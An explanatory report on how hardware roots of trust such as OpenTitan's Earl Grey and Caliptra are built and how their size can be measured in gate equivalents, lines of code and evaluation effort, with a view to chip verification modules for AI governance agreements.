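# The Size of Hardware Roots of Trust and of AI Chip Verification Modules

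## Hardware roots of trust and how their size is measured

A hardware root of trust is a small chip, or a block of circuitry inside a larger chip, that a computer depends on for secure start-up and for signed reports about itself. It consists of the hardware and the first firmware (the software that runs inside it) that the rest of the system must trust because no lower layer checks them. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in its glossary entry *roots of trust* as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted." The ISO/IEC definition, which the Estonian glossary AKIT reproduces in its entry *root of trust*, adds that the component has to behave as expected because nobody can detect when it does not.

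The trusted computing base, a related but broader concept, is all the hardware and software whose failure would break a given security claim. Its extent therefore depends on the claim. It may be little more than the root of trust if the claim is that a server started with firmware its owner approved. If the claim is that an AI chip performed fewer than a certain number of operations last month, the trusted computing base also includes whatever counts the operations and whatever carries the count to the part that signs it. NIST's *Roots of Trust* notes that a vulnerability in any underlying component can compromise the security mechanisms that rely on it.

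Governments that agreed to limit AI development might want evidence for claims of the second sort. A verification module would be a root of trust extended to give the parties to such an agreement evidence about how an AI chip is used. Any estimate of its size has to start from existing roots of trust and what their size figures mean.

### One boot, step by step

Earl Grey, a security chip from the open-source OpenTitan project, is a good example because OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* publicly documents its boot process. At power-on, memory-protection hardware lets the processor execute only the ROM, code that nobody can change after manufacture. The designers kept this code as simple as they could. After minimal set-up, it loads a manifest for the next stage, ROM_EXT. The manifest gives the start and end of that stage's code and contains its signatures.

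The ROM then computes a digest of ROM_EXT's code and selected facts about the device, such as its identity number. A digest is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the input changes. The ROM checks the signatures on this digest against public keys stored in one-time-programmable memory. These keys belong to the "Silicon Creator", the entity that set the chip up at manufacture. If the check fails, the ROM tries a second stored copy of ROM_EXT, and if that fails too, the chip does not boot. The ROM makes ROM_EXT executable and jumps to it only after a successful check. ROM_EXT then repeats the procedure for the first piece of the device owner's code, using the owner's keys.

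This chain of checks is secure boot. The Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware, defines it as verifying the integrity of all code before that code may execute. Measured boot separately records which code ran, whether or not anyone approved it. In Earl Grey, a hardware key manager starts with a secret root key and mixes in a measurement (again a digest) of each stage, while hiding the key values from software. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that search root-of-trust code for bugs, explains that modified firmware therefore gets different keys.

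In attestation, a device uses those keys to sign a statement about its identity and the code it is running. On each boot, Earl Grey assembles a chain of certificates in which each stage's key signs the key and measurements of the next. A remote verifier can follow the chain back to its end, a certificate that the manufacturer endorsed. Under OpenTitan's design, a new owner does not have to trust previous owners but still has to trust the Silicon Creator.

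The ROM and the circuit itself stay fixed for the life of the chip. Design tools generate the circuit from source code written at register-transfer level (RTL), which describes how data moves between storage elements from one clock tick to the next. MacDonald and colleagues note that a flaw in either the ROM or the circuit persists in every device the manufacturer ships, whereas the owner or the Silicon Creator can replace later firmware.

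### Four families

*OpenTitan*, a page from lowRISC, the organisation that runs the project, describes several versions of the design. Earl Grey is a discrete chip that Nuvoton manufactures and Google uses in several products. Darjeeling is a subsystem built into a larger chip, and the company Rivos has announced its use in server processors. Peppermint is an integrated version for small devices such as wearables. All of them provide a processor, memory and cryptographic hardware with countermeasures against physical attack. The open design leaves out the analog parts (such as the source of random numbers), the foundry's own memory blocks and vendor-specific software, most of which is closed. An integrated version may also need code specific to its host chip. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* proposes a second ROM partition for this code, so two products with nominally the same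 root of trust could differ in their permanent code.

Caliptra is a block that chip companies build into data-centre processors, AI accelerators and storage drives. The slides for CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* list AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as its founders. In its original, passive mode, the host chip runs its own boot code and sends Caliptra a measurement of each stage before executing it. Caliptra stores these measurements and signs reports of them. A newer mode adds a second microcontroller and handles secure boot for the whole chip. The Caliptra specification excludes foundry components, analog parts, countermeasures in the physical layout, certification, and any attack that involves opening the chip's package. Its threat table lists the host chip sending Caliptra false measurements, but leaves the mitigation column blank. This gap matters a good deal for a verification module,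 because Caliptra's signature does not show that the measurements are true.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a standardised security processor, and a discrete TPM has its own chip. Its designers aimed to add a dollar or less to the price of a PC, so they made it passive, acting only on commands from the computer's software. Its central feature is a set of registers that software can extend but not overwrite. To record a measurement *m*, the TPM replaces the old register value with hash(old value, *m*), so the final value depends on every measurement and, as slides from Intel illustrate, on their order. Microsoft's *The Trusted Platform Module (TPM)* lists disk encryption and device health checks among its uses. The TPM does not stop bad code from running, whereas Google's own discrete chip, Titan, holds the main processor in reset until it has verified the boot firmware, according to Google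 Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*. According to the same page, an attacker with physical access may be able to tamper with the connection to a standard TPM, which is one reason Google's newer designs put the root of trust inside the chip it protects.

The term "secure enclave" has two meanings, and which one applies greatly affects how an enclave's size can be measured. It can mean a separate security processor inside a larger chip, such as the one in Apple's phones. lowRISC uses the term in this sense for Darjeeling. Such an enclave protects keys and runs its own small body of code, but it generally cannot observe what the main processor is doing. The term can also mean an isolated execution mode of the main processor, as in Intel's Software Guard Extensions, which keep a region of memory out of reach of the operating system. This kind can protect ordinary programs while they run, but it has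 no separate block to measure because the protection relies on the main processor's own circuits and microcode. The added hardware may be modest while the trusted computing base includes much of a very large processor.

### Three measures of size

Circuit area is the usual measure for hardware. A synthesis tool turns RTL into standard cells, the small ready-made gates in a foundry's library, and circuitry built from these is called logic. Macros are larger ready-made blocks, such as memories and input/output pads, which the designer places whole. To compare areas, engineers divide by the area of the simplest common gate, a two-input NAND:

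gate equivalents (GE) = circuit area ÷ area of one two-input NAND gate

If a NAND gate occupied half a square micrometre, a block of 50,000 square micrometres would come to 100,000 GE, or 100 kGE. In *Report on Lightweight Cryptography*, McKay, Bassham and colleagues (2017) caution that the unit depends on the manufacturing process, though engineers often treat it as independent, and that gate counts from different technologies cannot be compared directly. The count also depends on the design tools. *Insights from Basilisk* (2024) describes work on open-source synthesis tools that cut the logic of one processor design from 1.8 to 1.1 million GE. A similar difference between two roots of trust could therefore come from the tools alone.

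Lines of code measure how much RTL and firmware a reviewer would read. The total depends on whether the count includes comments, tests, third-party libraries and generated files. Evaluation effort, the third and loosest measure, covers the time, money and depth of expert scrutiny that a design has received or would need, from a few weeks of code review to laboratory attacks and formal certification.

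A block's gate count can be a poor measure of how hard the block is to review. OpenTitan's *CHIP_EARLGREY_ASIC Synthesis Results* (2024), in its report of 4 March 2024, lists Earl Grey's main memory at 724.3 kGE of macro and 15.7 kGE of logic. The memory takes up 17% of the chip's total area but accounts for only 0.6% of its logic. The macro is one storage cell repeated many times, so a reviewer who understands that cell and the circuits that address it understands nearly all of the macro.

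The same chip has four identical serial ports at 21.8 kGE each, or 87.2 kGE in total. Its key manager, the block that derives the secret keys described above, is almost the same size at 87.4 kGE. The ports are easier to review, because a reviewer has to understand only one simple design, while a subtle mistake in the key manager could expose the device's identity. A thousand copies of the port would total 21,800 kGE, but the reviewer would still have only one port to understand, plus the wiring between the copies. A gate count is also of little use without a date and source revision, because the source code changes. Seven weeks after these figures, OpenTitan used the same tool and foundry data on newer source code and reported 10.8 kGE per serial port, with the key manager almost unchanged in size.

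Counting lines of code works better in these cases, because a thousand copies take only a short loop in RTL and a memory macro takes a few lines to connect. But a higher line count can also reflect added protection. OpenTitan's firmware repeats some checks immediately after making them, and stores true and false as 0x739 and 0x1d4 rather than 1 and 0, so that an attacker who flips one bit or disturbs one instruction cannot get past a check. MacDonald and colleagues cite both as countermeasures that an uninformed reader could mistake for redundant code. Line counts can also miss security flaws. Caliptra's firmware once accepted certain commands without checking whether the caller had the right to issue them, and this omission added no lines.

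Evaluation effort tracks difficulty most closely, because evaluators spend little time on familiar components such as serial ports. It also depends on what the client asked for. When the security firm NCC Group (2023) audited Caliptra, it examined the three stages of firmware, and Microsoft supplied the objectives and areas of focus. A long evaluation may reflect a complicated design, a demanding standard or a large budget.

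### Size and distrust of the manufacturer

Commercial roots of trust mostly protect an honest manufacturer and its customers against everybody else. Google gives its Titan chips their identities in a locked, unstaffed room, where each chip generates its own secret without revealing it to the provisioning machine. These precautions guard against thieves and dishonest contractors, but a foreign government would still have to trust Google's account of how the room works.

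Caliptra goes somewhat further. The vendor endorses each chip's factory identity, but the owner can later program fresh random values into the chip's fuses to create a new identity, which someone who had stolen the factory secret could not derive. The owner still relies partly on the factory identity when first enrolling the chip. The scheme also assumes that the circuit matches the published design. A hardware trojan, a deliberate hidden change to a chip's design or manufacture that serves an attacker, could leak both identities or sign whatever its maker wanted.

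A state that distrusts the manufacturer therefore has to inspect, and a larger design takes more work because inspectors must read every line of RTL or firmware and any gate could hide a malicious change. Repeated blocks reduce the work of reviewing a design much more than the work of inspecting a finished chip. If a design contains a thousand identical serial ports, reviewers need to read only one. But an attacker could have altered a single copy in the silicon, so inspectors of the chip would have to examine every copy or a large enough random sample. Macros raise a similar difficulty. A memory array is easy to understand in principle, but its layout is typically closed and belongs to the foundry, which is the party under suspicion. Total area is therefore a better guide to the work of inspecting a physical chip than to the work of reviewing a design.

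A small root of trust can still contain a hardware trojan. A trigger circuit that detects a single secret value on a 64-bit bus needs about 63 two-input gates and some inverters, or roughly 100 GE. This estimate is based on the gate count alone and excludes whatever the trojan does once triggered. The trigger is about half a percent of the size of one of Earl Grey's serial ports as of March 2024, so shrinking a root of trust from 2,000 kGE to 200 kGE would still leave ample room for it. NIST's *Metrics and Methodology for Hardware Security Constructs* (2025) accordingly bases its assessment of hardware on known types of weakness and the attacks that exploit them, not on size.

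## Gate counts of OpenTitan and Caliptra

OpenTitan and Caliptra are both open designs with public gate counts. The OpenTitan project posted automatically generated reports that break down the area of Earl Grey, its discrete chip, into more than 40 blocks. Microsoft has given only a total and a rough split for Caliptra.

### How a synthesis report comes about

Synthesis produces a netlist, a list of standard cells and the connections between them. OpenTitan uses Design Compiler, a commercial tool from Synopsys that Cornell University's *ECE 5745 Tutorial 4* also uses. In OpenTitan's set-up, one command starts a script that runs the whole process. The tool first reads the source files and checks that they are well formed (analysis), then works out the full hierarchy of blocks, including every copy of a repeated circuit (elaboration). Next it compiles the design, choosing cells that let signals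 arrive within the target clock period. Finally, it adds up the cell areas for each block. These areas leave out the gaps and wiring of a real chip because the cells have not yet been placed or wired.

OpenTitan's report of 1 March 2024 comes from a routine synthesis run on unfinished source code. The tool logged 14 flow errors, one elaboration error, five compile errors and many thousands of warnings. The main clock has a period of 8.5 nanoseconds, and the slowest path on it missed its deadline by 321.86 nanoseconds, almost 38 clock periods. A real circuit is unlikely to be that slow, so the cause is probably a mistake in the timing constraints. Still, synthesis tools often enlarge a circuit to make it faster, so the area figures from this run are provisional.

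### Where Earl Grey's gates are

The 1 March report gives 2,469.6 kGE of logic and 1,866.7 kGE of macros, or 4,336.3 kGE in all. Registers, which hold bits from one clock tick to the next, make up 44% of the logic. The rest is combinational, meaning gates whose output depends only on their present inputs. The largest blocks, with HMAC added for comparison, are:

| Block | Function | Logic (kGE) | Share of logic |
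|---|---|---|---|
| KMAC | SHA-3 hashes and keyed message authentication | 472.5 | 19.1% |
| OTBN | Big-number arithmetic for public-key cryptography | 300.5 | 12.2% |
| Ibex core | 32-bit processor that runs the firmware | 192.7 | 7.8% |
| CSRNG | Random number generator | 129.3 | 5.2% |
| OTP controller | Access to one-time-programmable memory | 118.1 | 4.8% |
| AES | Symmetric encryption | 113.3 | 4.6% |
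| Entropy source | Collection of random noise | 110.8 | 4.5% |
| Flash controller | Access to flash memory | 107.3 | 4.3% |
| Key manager | Derivation of secret keys | 87.2 | 3.5% |
| Alert handler | Response to signs of attack | 78.2 | 3.2% |
| HMAC | SHA-256 hashes and message authentication | 32.7 | 1.3% |

The four cryptographic accelerators (KMAC, OTBN, AES and HMAC) total 919.0 kGE. The key manager and the four blocks that generate and distribute random numbers add 369.8 kGE. Together, these nine blocks make up 1,288.8 kGE, or 52% of the logic. The processor that runs all the firmware accounts for less than 8%.

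Part of the cryptographic area is for resisting physical attack. An attacker who measures a chip's power consumption while it handles a secret can sometimes work out the secret. KMAC counters this with masking, which splits each secret value into two random-looking shares and computes on them separately. The circuit needs two copies of most steps of the hash function, one for each share. One step, Chi, combines bits and needs special multipliers that never bring the two shares of a secret together. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* explains that the designers used 800 of these multipliers instead of 1,600 to balance area against protection. According to a copy of the KMAC documentation from Open Se Cura, a Google project, the multipliers need 800 bits of fresh randomness and an extra 3,200 flip-flops (one-bit registers), and the masked logic for each round of the hash takes more than twice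 the area of an unmasked version. Masking therefore adds to the demand on the random number generators. Because the 800 multipliers are identical, KMAC probably makes up a smaller fraction of what a reviewer has to read than of the gates.

Earl Grey also uses about 427 kGE, or 17% of its logic, to communicate with other chips through serial ports, bus controllers, a USB interface, pin controls and similar blocks. This is more than twice the size of the processor. *Insights from Basilisk* puts Iguana, an open design that runs Linux and has a 64-bit processor, a memory controller and a display output, at about 2 million GE. The foundry and tools differ, so the comparison is rough, but a discrete root of trust is evidently about as large as a small general-purpose computer.

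All of the macro area comes from eight rows. The largest are the main memory at 724.3 kGE, the ring of input/output pads at 549.9 kGE and the one-time-programmable memory at 284.7 kGE. The flash controller and the analogue block are each listed with zero macro area, although the finished chip has both flash memory and analogue circuits. The total of 4,336.3 kGE therefore leaves out the analogue circuits and the flash memory, which can be large.

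### How much the count moves

Five days earlier, on 25 February, OpenTitan had reported 2,194.0 kGE of logic, using the same tool and foundry data. The later count is 275.6 kGE, or 12.6%, higher. The KMAC block accounts for all of the increase, having grown by 283.5 kGE, from 189.0 to 472.5 kGE, while the rest of the chip shrank slightly.

The reports contain no explanation for the growth. Switching on masking probably did not cause it. Masking more than doubles the area of the round logic, but it would also have added those 3,200 flip-flops. At several gate equivalents each, they should come to well over 10 kGE, and KMAC's registers grew by only 2.0 kGE. Nearly all the growth was in combinational gates, which could result from a source change that duplicated some logic or stopped the tool from simplifying it.

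Other reports from the same months show that the jump was the largest of several movements:

| Report (2024) | Combinational (kGE) | Registers (kGE) | All logic (kGE) | Macros (kGE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan, 25 January | 1,101.7 | 1,088.6 | 2,190.3 | 1,863.2 |
| OpenTitan, 25 February | 1,113.3 | 1,080.7 | 2,194.0 | 1,863.2 |
| OpenTitan, 29 February | 1,406.0 | 1,082.5 | 2,488.5 | 1,866.7 |
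| OpenTitan, 1 March | 1,386.1 | 1,083.5 | 2,469.6 | 1,866.7 |
| OpenTitan, 6 March | 1,409.6 | 1,128.0 | 2,537.5 | 1,866.7 |
| OpenTitan, 24 March | 1,267.6 | 1,094.0 | 2,361.6 | 1,838.3 |
| OpenTitan, 25 March | 1,264.0 | 997.7 | 2,261.7 | 1,838.3 |
| OpenTitan, 2 May | 1,263.2 | 998.3 | 2,261.5 | 1,838.3 |

The highest logic figure is 16% above the lowest. Between 24 and 25 March the chip shrank by about 100 kGE, nearly all of it in registers. The block figures for 2 May suggest that the reduction was in the four serial ports and three I2C controllers (I2C is a simple link between chips), which are together 93.2 kGE smaller than on 1 March, mostly in registers. By May, KMAC had fallen back to 344.8 kGE and HMAC had doubled to 67.0 kGE.

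These reports therefore support no estimate of Earl Grey's logic more precise than about 2.2 to 2.5 million GE. The proportions are more reliable. Cryptography, keys and randomness took 46% of the logic on 25 February and 52% on both 1 March and 2 May, and the processor stayed between 7.8% and 8.9%. Unrelated changes could easily hide a new function of, say, 100 kGE in a comparison of chip totals a month apart. A fair measurement would use the same tool and foundry data, change only that function, and compare the figures block by block.

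Even the May figures predate the finished design, since OpenTitan was still testing a release candidate for Earl Grey 1.0.0 in August 2024.

### What a physical layout adds

*Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (Ciani, Parisi and colleagues, 2024) reports the physical layout of an adapted Earl Grey as a block inside a larger research chip on a 22-nanometre process. The block occupied 1.7 mm² of the 7.28 mm² chip. The paper describes this as about 30%, but dividing the two areas gives 23%.

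To save space, the team cut the flash memory from 2 MB to 64 KB and emulated it with ordinary SRAM. The flash controller and its memory were still the largest item in the layout, at about 35% of the OpenTitan block, or roughly 0.6 mm², partly because the team shrank only the main data banks and left several smaller partitions at their original size. OTBN took about 11%, and KMAC, AES and HMAC took at most 3.9% each. The synthesis reports count the flash memory as zero, so an inspector who planned the work from the synthesis total alone could badly underestimate the silicon to examine. A product with real flash would have different proportions.

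Ciani and colleagues also omitted from the layout the analogue sensors that detect tampering. They replaced the source of true randomness with a simple pseudo-random generator, and the one-time-programmable memory with a fixed ROM. That is reasonable for a research prototype, but a product would need all three missing parts.

The relative sizes of OTBN and KMAC offer a rough check on the KMAC jump. In the layout, OTBN is almost three times the size of KMAC or more. In the February synthesis report, OTBN with its memories is about twice the size of KMAC, while in the 1 March report KMAC is larger. The layout therefore fits the smaller KMAC figure much better. Ciani and colleagues may have started from an older revision, so the comparison does not settle which figure is right for the final chip.

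They also point out that a designer could remove OTBN without losing secure boot, because the Ibex processor can do the same RSA arithmetic (used to check signatures) more slowly in software. OTBN, which makes up about 12% of Earl Grey's logic, is therefore there mainly for speed. A verification module that signed a report once an hour might manage without it.

### Caliptra's 1.64 million gates

*Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on a Microsoft engineering blog, puts the complete Caliptra subsystem at 1,640,145 gates. About 62% of these, or roughly 1.02 million, are in the cryptographic accelerators, the key vault and the key mover. The remaining 0.62 million or so are in the processor cores, the interface to the host chip and the recovery interfaces. Version 2.1 has accelerators for quantum-resistant signatures and key exchange, which, like KMAC, include countermeasures against power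 measurement.

Earl Grey's accelerators and key manager came to 725 kGE on 25 February 2024, 1,006 kGE on 1 March and 920 kGE in May. The 1 March figure is within about 1% of Caliptra's, but this match is a coincidence, since it depends on the date chosen.

Bryankel also does not define "gate". If it means gate equivalents, the figure measures area, as OpenTitan's does. If it means cells in the netlist, a flip-flop counts once even though it occupies several times the area of a NAND gate, so Caliptra's area could be well above 1.64 million gate equivalents.

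Gate counts depend at least as much on which parts of the design are included. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification* for version 2.0 shows that the Caliptra core connects to all its main memories through external interfaces: the boot ROM, the processor's code and data memories, the mailbox for exchanging data with the host chip, and eight more memories for the quantum-resistant cryptography. A logic count excludes all of these. The mailbox alone is 256 KiB. If Earl Grey's main memory holds 128 KiB and the mailbox takes the same area per bit as that memory, the mailbox would be equivalent to about 1,450 kGE, almost as much as the entire published gate count.

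The two designs also differ in their pads and analogue parts. Earl Grey is a separate chip, so its total includes 550 kGE of pads, whereas Caliptra is a block inside another chip and needs none. The surrounding chip also supplies Caliptra's raw random noise and sets its fuses (the one-time-programmable bits) before Caliptra starts up. An evaluator who looked only at the Caliptra block would therefore miss circuits that its secrets depend on. Earl Grey's total includes 403 kGE for one-time-programmable memory and its controller.

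Caliptra's size depends on whether the count covers only the core or the whole subsystem. In passive mode, the core only answers requests, and integrators must disable the engine that starts transfers on the host chip's bus. Subsystem mode enables that engine and adds the means to unlock debugging, recover firmware and let other processors start running code once Caliptra has approved it. Microsoft's figure is for the subsystem, so it overstates the size of the passive core and is closer to Earl Grey in what it covers. Faster designs also tend to need larger gates, and CHIPS Alliance validates Caliptra at 400 MHz, whereas the target for Earl Grey in the synthesis reports is about 118 MHz.

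Without the blocks that communicate with other chips, which take 336 to 427 kGE, Earl Grey's logic comes to an estimated 1.8 to 2.0 million GE across the reports of 25 February, 1 March and 2 May. Caliptra's 1.64 million is a little lower, but uncertainty about how a gate is defined could easily reverse the order, so the figures don't show which design is smaller. By these figures, both designs contain around 2 million gates of logic, and cryptography takes about half or more of it.

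### Size relative to an AI chip

A two-input NAND gate in ordinary CMOS technology has four transistors, which gives a rough conversion for logic:

2,469,600 GE × 4 = 9.9 million transistors

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion transistors. Earl Grey's logic would have an estimated 0.012% of that number. If Caliptra's 1,640,145 gates are gate equivalents, they would be about 6.6 million transistors, or 0.008% of the H100's total. Using OpenTitan's February figure instead of the March one would lower Earl Grey's share to 0.011%.

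The conversion does not work for macros. Gate equivalents measure area, and a memory packs its transistors much more tightly than logic does, while a pad uses a lot of area for few transistors. Counting its memories would raise a root of trust's share of the H100 above these percentages, though the share would still be very small.

Silicon cost is therefore a weak reason to keep a verification module as small as today's roots of trust. A module ten times the size of Earl Grey would have about 100 million logic transistors, equal to only about 0.12% of the H100's total transistor count. Ease of inspection is a much stronger reason, because a suspicious party would have to check all of those transistors, plus the memories.

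## Lines of code in OpenTitan and Caliptra

Checking a root of trust before manufacture requires reading its source code, and published line counts for OpenTitan can differ by a factor of 65. *HWE-Bench* (Cui, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on real hardware bugs, lists OpenTitan at 1,540,000 lines, a figure that covers all the code in the repository, including tests and firmware. MacDonald and colleagues list 23,500 lines for the top level of the project's Earl Grey chip, counting only the hardware source that connects the chip's blocks and some blocks specific to that chip.

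The number of lines in a whole repository is a poor guide to the size of a design. In the same list, the repository for Ibex, the small processor that makes up about 8% of Earl Grey's logic, has 551,000 lines. The hardware repository for Caliptra, a complete root of trust, has 364,000, although Caliptra is the larger design. The Ibex repository presumably also contains a lot of test and third-party code.

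### Caliptra's firmware, stage by stage

MacDonald and colleagues count 37.0k lines of Rust in release 2.1.0 of Caliptra's core firmware (March 2026). The count covers ten packages, including the ROM, the first mutable code (FMC), the runtime and their shared drivers. They also give 12.5k lines for the runtime alone, 14.3k for the DICE Protection Environment (DPE), and 12.8k for the ROM and protocol code of the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU). The DPE derives identities for other parts of the host chip, and the MCU is the second microcontroller in Caliptra's newer subsystem mode.

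Adding all four figures would give 76.6k lines but count the runtime twice. The DPE and MCU code have their own repositories, so they should not overlap with the core:

core 37.0k + DPE 14.3k + MCU ROM and protocols 12.8k = 64.1k lines (estimate)

Without the MCU, which passive mode does not use, the estimate is 51.3k lines. Both sums are reliable only if the counts come from similar dates and follow the same rules. The counts may include some test code, because Rust programmers often put unit tests in the same files as the code they test.

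The ROM runs first and checks the signature on a manifest, then checks the FMC and runtime images against that manifest. The FMC derives the runtime's identity under DICE, a standard for deriving keys from firmware measurements. The runtime then keeps running until the next reset. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.0.1*, it sleeps until the host chip sends a command through the mailbox, executes the command, writes a response and goes back to sleep. If a reset interrupts an operation, the runtime disables attestation because its internal state may be corrupt.

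The runtime has more than 100 mailbox commands and averages fewer than 125 lines of its own code per command. Some commands return certificates or update measurement registers. Others encrypt, hash or sign data for the host chip, or check its firmware against a signed list of up to 127 image hashes. Version 2.1 also supports OCP LOCK, a scheme for managing the encryption keys of storage drives.

A verification module might need only a few of these commands. The most useful is probably the "quote" command. In CHIPS Alliance's specification, it signs the contents of 32 measurement registers together with a number chosen by the caller, so the caller knows the report is fresh. Removing the other commands would shorten a review considerably. Caliptra's hardware controls access to the mailbox, but the firmware has to check whether each caller may issue each command, so every extra command is another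 place where a check could be missing. However, CHIPS Alliance intends chip companies to adopt the reference code without modification, and a stripped-down version would benefit less from other people's reviews of the standard one.

The source count also doesn't reflect repetition in the finished firmware. The three stages share driver source where possible, but the runtime's binary contains its own copy of each driver, so someone inspecting the machine code would have to check every copy.

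The MCU adds its own ROM and firmware to Caliptra's. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK*, the MCU's ROM releases Caliptra from reset at power-on, passes it the non-secret fuse values and locks the security settings. It then reads the settings back to check that no other part of the chip changed them before they were locked. Finally, it has Caliptra load and verify the MCU's main firmware, and triggers a reset to start that firmware.

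That main firmware makes up most of the MCU's code. It uses the kernel of Tock, a third-party operating system, and handles firmware updates, attestation and messages to other components. The 12.8k lines cover only the ROM and protocol code, so Tock, the hardware drivers and any applications that the chip company writes would add to the total. Leaving the main firmware out of a review would be risky, because one lock, which protects the hashes of the vendor's public keys, stays writable after the ROM finishes. The design relies on the main firmware not to tamper with that lock.

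### OpenTitan's and OpenPRoT's firmware

MacDonald and colleagues count 1.3k lines of C across 23 files in OpenTitan's ROM_EXT, the first updatable stage. ROM_EXT checks the owner's firmware and restricts that firmware's access to sensitive parts of the chip. It also handles requests from the firmware, for example to raise the minimum permitted firmware version or transfer the chip to a new owner.

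1,300 lines seem too few to contain all the drivers, signature checks and certificate code that ROM_EXT needs. The count covers only the files selected for one scan, and ROM_EXT also uses libraries elsewhere in the repository, such as a shared file that defines special values for true and false that resist bit flips. The count also excludes the ROM that runs before ROM_EXT.

Caliptra's published line count for its core firmware is 28 times that of ROM_EXT, but Caliptra's count includes the ROM and shared drivers, while ROM_EXT's does not. Google's *OpenTitan at one year* (2020) reports that by December 2020 the project had 15,000 lines of C drivers for its hardware blocks and 8,000 lines of tests for them. ROM_EXT may use few of those drivers, so adding all 15,000 lines to its count would be wrong.

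OpenPRoT is open-source firmware for a root of trust that checks the firmware of a server's other components before letting them start. Its platform services have 7.8k lines of Rust. This count excludes the small kernel they run on, which comes from another project, Pigweed.

### Hardware source and its tests

The 23.5k lines for Earl Grey's top level are in SystemVerilog, the language of OpenTitan's RTL. They include the flash controller and the alert handler, which together made up about 7.5% of the chip's logic in the synthesis report of 1 March 2024. The count excludes tests, generated register files, and blocks that OpenTitan shares between chips. KMAC, OTBN and the Ibex core, also excluded, made up 39% of the logic in that report.

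*RTLocating* (Xing, Lu et al., 2026), a study of AI tools that find which hardware code to change, reports 237,796 lines of SystemVerilog in 37 OpenTitan blocks. The median block has 4,482 lines. The largest, a serial interface called spi_device, has 32,155, more than the count for Earl Grey's top level. The paper excludes tests and generated files from its dataset of code changes but does not specify whether the line count also excludes them. Generated register code might explain some of spi_device's size.

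OpenTitan reports more than 446,000 lines of SystemVerilog for design and verification combined. There is no official split, but the ratio can be roughly estimated in two ways. Google's 2020 figures were 141,000 lines in total and 66,000 lines of test code. If the total included all the test code, 75,000 lines were design, which gives 0.88 lines of test code per line of design. If Xing and colleagues' count is all design code and covers nearly all of the project's design, about 208,000 of today's 446,000 lines are for verification, which again gives 0.88. The match is probably partly luck, because any tests in Xing and colleagues' count would raise the second ratio.

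By these estimates, there is slightly less test code than design code. Excluding generated files from the design count could easily reverse this. If a little over 9,000 of the 75,000 design lines in 2020 were generated, there was more test code than hand-written design code.

Test code can be longer than the design it tests because it has to create many situations and work out the correct behaviour in each. OpenTitan requires a test plan and a separate test environment for every block, built with UVM, a standard SystemVerilog framework. To test a serial port, for example, the environment simulates the processor on one side and the outside device on the other. It generates random but legal traffic, predicts the right response and compares it with what the port does. Engineers also write formal properties, which are statements about the design that a tool tries to prove for every possible input.

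Additional code then measures how thorough the tests were. OpenTitan's *Available Data* lists four kinds of coverage: how much of the design's code ran, which signals switched between high and low, which formal assertions the tests triggered, and which planned features and situations the tests covered. A single line of RTL may need tests for normal use, bad input and a badly timed reset.

Test code does not run inside the finished chip, so an inspector who reads the whole design can leave it out of the trusted computing base, but one who accepts passing tests as evidence has to trust the tests too. Random tests are also weak against a deliberate trojan. If a trojan activates only on one particular value on a 64-bit bus, each random value has a 1 in 2^64 chance of triggering it. Coverage reports might reveal circuitry that the tests never activated, but they would not show a trojan added during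 manufacture, because it is not in the source code being tested.

### What line counts miss

Rust's compiler rejects most code that could read or write the wrong memory, while reviewers of C code have to look for such errors by hand. Firmware that controls hardware directly still needs some Rust code marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for some of the memory safety checks. The compiler also doesn't detect missing permission checks, because code that accepts a command from an unauthorized caller can still be memory-safe. Line for line, Caliptra's firmware is therefore probably easier to check for memory errors than OpenTitan's, but not for missing permission checks.

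Caliptra and OpenTitan do much of their cryptography in hardware accelerators, which firmware counts exclude. If a designer removed OpenTitan's OTBN accelerator and did its arithmetic in software, the gate count would fall but the firmware count would rise. OTBN also runs small programs written in its own assembly language, which a count of C and SystemVerilog would miss. A fair comparison of two roots of trust would have to include the implementation of each algorithm, whether in hardware or software.

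The compiler is part of the trusted computing base because it produces the machine code that the chip runs. A compromised compiler could add a back door that is not in the source. Modern compilers have millions of lines, far more than any of the firmware here. CHIPS Alliance provides repeatable builds for the MCU firmware, so a second party can compile the same source and compare the result bit for bit. A match would rule out tampering with only one party's build, but if both used the same compromised compiler, their builds would contain the same back door. Synthesis tools pose the same problem for hardware, and the one OpenTitan uses is closed-source.

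Generated register files also matter for security, because registers can hold the lock bits and access settings that firmware relies on. A reviewer could read the short description from which a program generates each file, but would then have to trust or review that program too. Reading the generated file avoids this but means going through many repetitive lines.

The table lists each count with its main exclusions. The indented runtime figure is part of the core figure above it, so adding the two would count the runtime code twice.

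| Component | Language | Lines | Excluded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra core firmware | Rust | 37.0k | DPE, MCU firmware | MacDonald and colleagues |
| – of which runtime | Rust | 12.5k | ROM, FMC, shared drivers, DPE | MacDonald and colleagues |
| Caliptra DPE | Rust | 14.3k | Core and MCU firmware | MacDonald and colleagues |
| Caliptra MCU ROM and protocols | Rust | 12.8k | Tock kernel, chip companies' own code | MacDonald and colleagues |
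| Caliptra core, DPE and MCU parts | Rust | 64.1k (estimate) | Tock kernel, chip companies' own code | Sum of the rows above, counting the runtime once |
| Caliptra hardware repository | All | 364k | Linked outside repositories; includes tests | Cui and colleagues |
| OpenTitan ROM_EXT | C | 1.3k | ROM, shared libraries, owner's firmware | MacDonald and colleagues |
| Earl Grey top level | SystemVerilog | 23.5k | Shared blocks, generated register files, tests | MacDonald and colleagues |
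| 37 OpenTitan blocks | SystemVerilog | 237.8k | Unclear for tests and generated files | Xing and colleagues |
| OpenTitan design and verification | SystemVerilog | 446k+ | Firmware | OpenTitan |
| OpenTitan repository | All | 1,540k | Linked outside repositories; includes tests | Cui and colleagues |
| OpenPRoT platform services | Rust | 7.8k | Pigweed kernel | MacDonald and colleagues |

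## What is public about the size of TPMs and secure enclaves

Companies that sell discrete TPMs and secure enclaves rarely publish gate counts or source code, so outsiders must infer their size from other evidence. A count of the actual code or circuit is strong evidence, and a count of closely related code, such as a standard's reference implementation, is moderate evidence. Memory capacities and lists of functions are weak evidence, because designs of very different sizes could fit the same description.

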